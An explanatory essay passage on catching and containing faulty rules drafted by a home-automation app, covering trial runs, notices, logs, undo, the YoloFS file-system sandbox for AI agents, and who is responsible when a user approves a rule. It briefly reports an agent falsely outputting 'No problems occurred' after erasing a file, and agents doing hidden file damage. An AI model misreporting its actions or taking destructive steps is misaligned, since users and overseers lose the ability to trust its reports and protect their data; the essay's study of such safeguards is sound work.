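Some faulty rules will get past any review screen. Even with the best of the four screens that Hossain and colleagues tested, people approved almost a quarter of the forbidden requests. A home app should therefore help the household find faulty active rules early and limit the damage.

Suppose Anna approves the first version of the heating-and-door rule without reading it. That version follows only her phone, so it could lock Ben out, but several safeguards could still help prevent this.

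### Finding the fault

The app can begin with a trial period, during which it watches for the trigger and records what the rule would have done, but sends no command to the lock or the thermostat. On Monday it might report, "At 8:10 this rule would have locked the front door and set the heating to 15 °C. Ben's phone was at home." Unlike a replay of past events before approval, a trial also works for a new lock that has no records. Until the trial ends, though, somebody in the household still has to lock the door by hand.

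A trial can reveal a fault only if the situation that exposes it comes up. If that happens on a fraction *q* of days, and the days are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* days is:

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If, on one day in three, Ben is still at home when Anna leaves, a week's trial has a 94% chance of including such a day. If a visitor is in the garden on one day in 30, the chance is 21% for a week's trial and 64% for a month's. Few households would wait months for a rule they wanted on Sunday, so the trial will usually end before a rare fault appears.

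After the rule goes live, the app can send a notice the first time the rule runs: "Locking the front door because Anna's phone has left. Ben's phone is still at home." The notice should go to Ben as well as Anna, since he is the one affected. If they leave together, the first run will look correct, so the app should send another notice the first time the rule runs with somebody else at home. People would soon stop reading notices if the app sent one for every run.

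A readable log helps people who notice an effect but don't know its cause. Ben never saw the review screen, so when he finds the living room cold he may blame the boiler. The log could show him this entry:

> **Thermostat: 15 °C since 8:10.** Set by the rule "Leaving home" when Anna's phone left. Anna approved this rule on Sunday. **[ Restore 20 °C ]**  **[ Stop this rule ]**

The software that carries out the rule should write the log, because a model's account of its own actions can be false. In one incident that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent output "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. If Ben leaves last and the door stays unlocked, the rule hasn't run, so the log has no entry unless the app also records departures that the rule ignored. The log also records Anna's movements, so the household should be able to choose who can read it and how long the app keeps it.

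### Limiting the damage

Limits on how often or how far a rule acts are useful even if nobody has noticed the fault. The app could lower the heating for at most ten hours and then restore the previous temperature, which would mostly make up for the missing step. But if the user went away for the weekend, the heating would come back on in an empty house.

A limit on how many messages a rule can move gives little protection when moving one message is enough to do the harm. For example, the rule that moves a bank's messages to a folder could pause after 20 messages in a day and ask the user to check. That would stop the rule if it started catching all of the user's mail, but the user could still miss a single fraud alert.

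An expiry date helps with rules that no longer suit the household. Anna may change her phone, or her father may move in. After six months the app could ask whether to keep the rule and show its record: "This rule ran 260 times. On 31 occasions someone unlocked the door within five minutes." Anna would then know much more than she did on that Sunday, although she may renew the rule as automatically as she approved it. The app also has to give notice before a rule lapses, or the household may keep believing that the door locks itself.

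### Confirmation and undo

Anna can use a confirmation well only if she imagines Ben in the kitchen on some future morning. Undo doesn't require that foresight, because someone only has to notice that something has gone wrong. But they have to notice in time and be able to reach the control. If the undo button is in an app, Ben can't use it when he is outside and his phone is indoors.

A standing rule needs two kinds of undo, one for the latest run and one for the rule itself. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems for AI agents distinguish rejecting a single action from rejecting a whole approach, and make it clearer which actions users can reverse. If a home app has a rule that locks the door, "Unlock now" should not delete the rule, and "Stop this rule" should make clear whether the door stays locked.

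Undo also has to preserve later choices. If the rule lowered the heating from 20 °C to 15 °C, undo should normally restore 20 °C, but not if Ben has since set it to 18 °C himself.

Many effects can be reversed on the device but not in people's lives.

| Action | What undo restores | What undo cannot restore |
|---|---|---|
| Set the heating to 15 °C | The earlier temperature | A cold evening |
| Lock the front door | An unlocked door | The hour Ben spent outside |
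| Move the bank's messages | The messages in the inbox | The time to react to a fraud alert |
| Send an automatic reply | Nothing, once it has arrived | The recipient's ignorance of it |

The app could hold an automatic reply for ten minutes so that the user can cancel it, as with the countdown before the door locks. The delay usually matters little for a reply, but it would be unsuitable for a smoke alarm.

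Designers of websites already have a standard that treats confirmation and undo as alternatives. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) set out how to make websites usable for people with disabilities, and W3C's *WCAG 2 Overview* dates version 2.2 to October 2023. Criterion 3.3.4 covers web pages on which users make legal commitments or financial transactions, change or delete data they control, or submit test answers. According to DAISY's *Error Prevention (Legal, Financial, Data)*, at least one of these must be true:

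- The user can reverse the submission.
- The software checks what the user entered for errors and lets the user correct them.
- The user can review, confirm and correct the information before finalising it.

W3C, the organisation that publishes the guidelines, gives the example of someone who buys a non-refundable airline ticket for the wrong day. People with reading disabilities may swap digits, and people with motor disabilities may hit the wrong key. The criterion is not meant to require confirmation for every save, so it probably doesn't cover an ordinary home rule. A rule on a web page that spends money or deletes files is closer to being covered. W3C's *Understanding SC 3.3.6 Error Prevention (All) (Level AAA)* describes a stricter criterion that applies the same three options to everything users submit.

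A page can satisfy criterion 3.3.4 just by asking the user to confirm an irreversible action, because any one option is enough. That works reasonably well for the airline ticket, since the traveller knows which day she meant. Confirmation alone protects less against errors in a generated rule, because the software may have made a mistake that the user doesn't recognise. An app that drafts rules should check the draft, ask for confirmation, and offer undo wherever it can.

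### Holding changes back until someone has seen them

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that applies undo to the work AI agents do on a computer's files. A file system is the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files. YoloFS puts a layer between the agent and the user's real files.

1. The agent works as usual, but YoloFS keeps every change in a separate area. The agent sees the changed files, while the originals stay as they were.
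2. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted.
3. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the agent can also go back to them if returning was the mistake.
4. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and either applies them to the real files or discards them. The agent can't do this itself.

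Nobody can undo the reading of a secret, so if a command tries to open a password file that no rule covers, YoloFS stops it and asks the user about that particular file. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS refuses access.

To test the system, Zhong and colleagues designed 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a tool that was supposed to check code for errors deleted some of it. Claude Code by itself failed to prevent the damage in ten of the tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it detected and reversed the damage in eight. In the remaining three, it accepted the changes because they seemed to fit the task, as when an installation script replaced the user's settings with standard ones. The original files were still safe because the user had not yet applied the changes.

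On 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting a file, Claude Code succeeded about as often with YoloFS as without it (99% and 98%). It needed the user's input an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS, compared with 0.9 without it.

These results show that holding changes back can preserve the chance to reject them. Whether people would use that chance is untested, because a program answered the permission requests and no human users took part. The three remaining cases are the ones in which a person would have to notice a plausible mistake at the end of a job. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so the list of changes was short. Still, a user reading that list has an advantage over someone reading a proposed command, because the list shows what actually happened.

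An email app could use the same method by listing the messages a new rule would move and leaving them in the inbox until the user agrees. The method suits a lock less well because a door can't be locked provisionally. Some damage to files is also permanent. Zhong and colleagues found at least some unrecoverable loss in 40% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks where they could tell whether the loss was recoverable.

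### The rule's first week

In the invented example below, the app runs a trial from Monday to Wednesday and lets the rule act from Thursday. Anna doesn't correct the rule when a fault is found, so that the example can show what each safeguard adds.

| When | What happens | How the household finds out | Cost to the household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 8:10 | Anna leaves while Ben is in the kitchen | The trial report lists a lock with Ben at home | A minute of reading |
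| Monday 9:05 | Ben leaves last, and the rule would do nothing | The trial report, but only if it covers departures the rule ignored | One more line to read |
| Thursday 8:10 | Anna leaves while Ben is putting the bins out, and the door locks | The first-run notice on both phones | Ben waits until one of them taps "Unlock now" |
| Thursday 17:30 | Anna comes home to a house at 15 °C | The log identifies the rule | A cold hour or so |
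| Saturday 10:30 | Anna and Ben drive off while her father is in the garden | He rings Anna, who unlocks the door | He waits outside, perhaps in the rain |

The trial is the most worthwhile protection here because it reveals the main fault on the first morning, before the fault inconveniences anyone. The heating fault is harder to reveal because the thermostat stays at 20 °C throughout the trial. To catch it, the app would have to track the setting the rule would have chosen and report that the house would still have been at 15 °C in the evening.

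On Thursday, a ten-hour limit would have turned the heating back up at 18:10, 40 minutes after Anna got home. If she had come home at seven, the fault would have done little harm, and she might never have noticed it. The expiry date does not protect her in the first week.

None of the early warnings helps Anna's father. His phone isn't registered, so the trial report and the notice would describe the house as empty. Only undo helps him, and only if he has a phone with him and Anna answers. A keypad or a spare key in the shed would protect him better than another line on the review screen.

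### Does approval make the user responsible?

When Ben complains about the locked door, the company behind the app could point out that Anna approved the rule. How fair that answer is depends on whether one thinks her click made her responsible for what the rule does.

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues against a similar approach in government. He examined 41 policy documents that call for people to oversee the algorithms used in courts, policing, welfare and other public services. Most research suggests that people can't reliably provide this oversight. They follow bad recommendations, and when they override an algorithm, they often make the decision worse.

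Green concludes that such policies can do harm by creating a false sense of security. An agency may adopt a flawed system because a person will check its output, then blame that person when something goes wrong. His example is a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The police chief blamed a bad investigation and said the technology had not failed. Yet he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and police leaders had chosen to use it.

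The same reasoning applies to part of Anna's case. The company decided that its software could replace "everyone" with one phone. The company can also see how often customers reverse such rules, while Anna sees only her own. If drafts are wrong so often that people must constantly correct them, Green would have the company improve the software or stop using it.

One could reply that people must be able to decide for themselves. It is Anna's home, and she may want a colder house or a stricter lock than the company would choose. If the company were blamed for every rule she approved, it might refuse to create any rule that could inconvenience somebody. Anna also differs from Green's officials, who make decisions about other people's liberty or income under an employer's instructions.

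This reply is right about Anna's preferences, but it doesn't excuse the company's mistakes. Green doesn't want to remove people from decisions. He wants agencies to justify a system and show that people can oversee it before putting it into use, and to keep monitoring it afterwards. For generated rules, responsibility could reasonably depend on what the user was able to see and change. If the screen plainly stated that the door would lock with Ben at home, and Anna chose that, the decision was hers. If the read-back described a different rule from the one that ran, as with the wrong sensors in RuleBot++, her click is no evidence that she accepted the fault. Cases in between are harder, such as an accurate line that the designer should have known most people would skip. Even a well-informed choice by Anna doesn't mean that Ben agreed.

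The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. Overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to stop the system in a safe state.

Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to protect users. Green cites studies in which the bias persisted after training. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

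Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, which would probably not include an app that drafts heating rules. Its duties also do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amending law moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

A home app could still adopt the requirement of a safe stop, but its designers would have to decide what "safe" means for a door. If Anna taps "Stop this rule" while Ben is in the garden, he needs the door unlocked, but if she taps it from the office while the house is empty, unlocking it would be a mistake.
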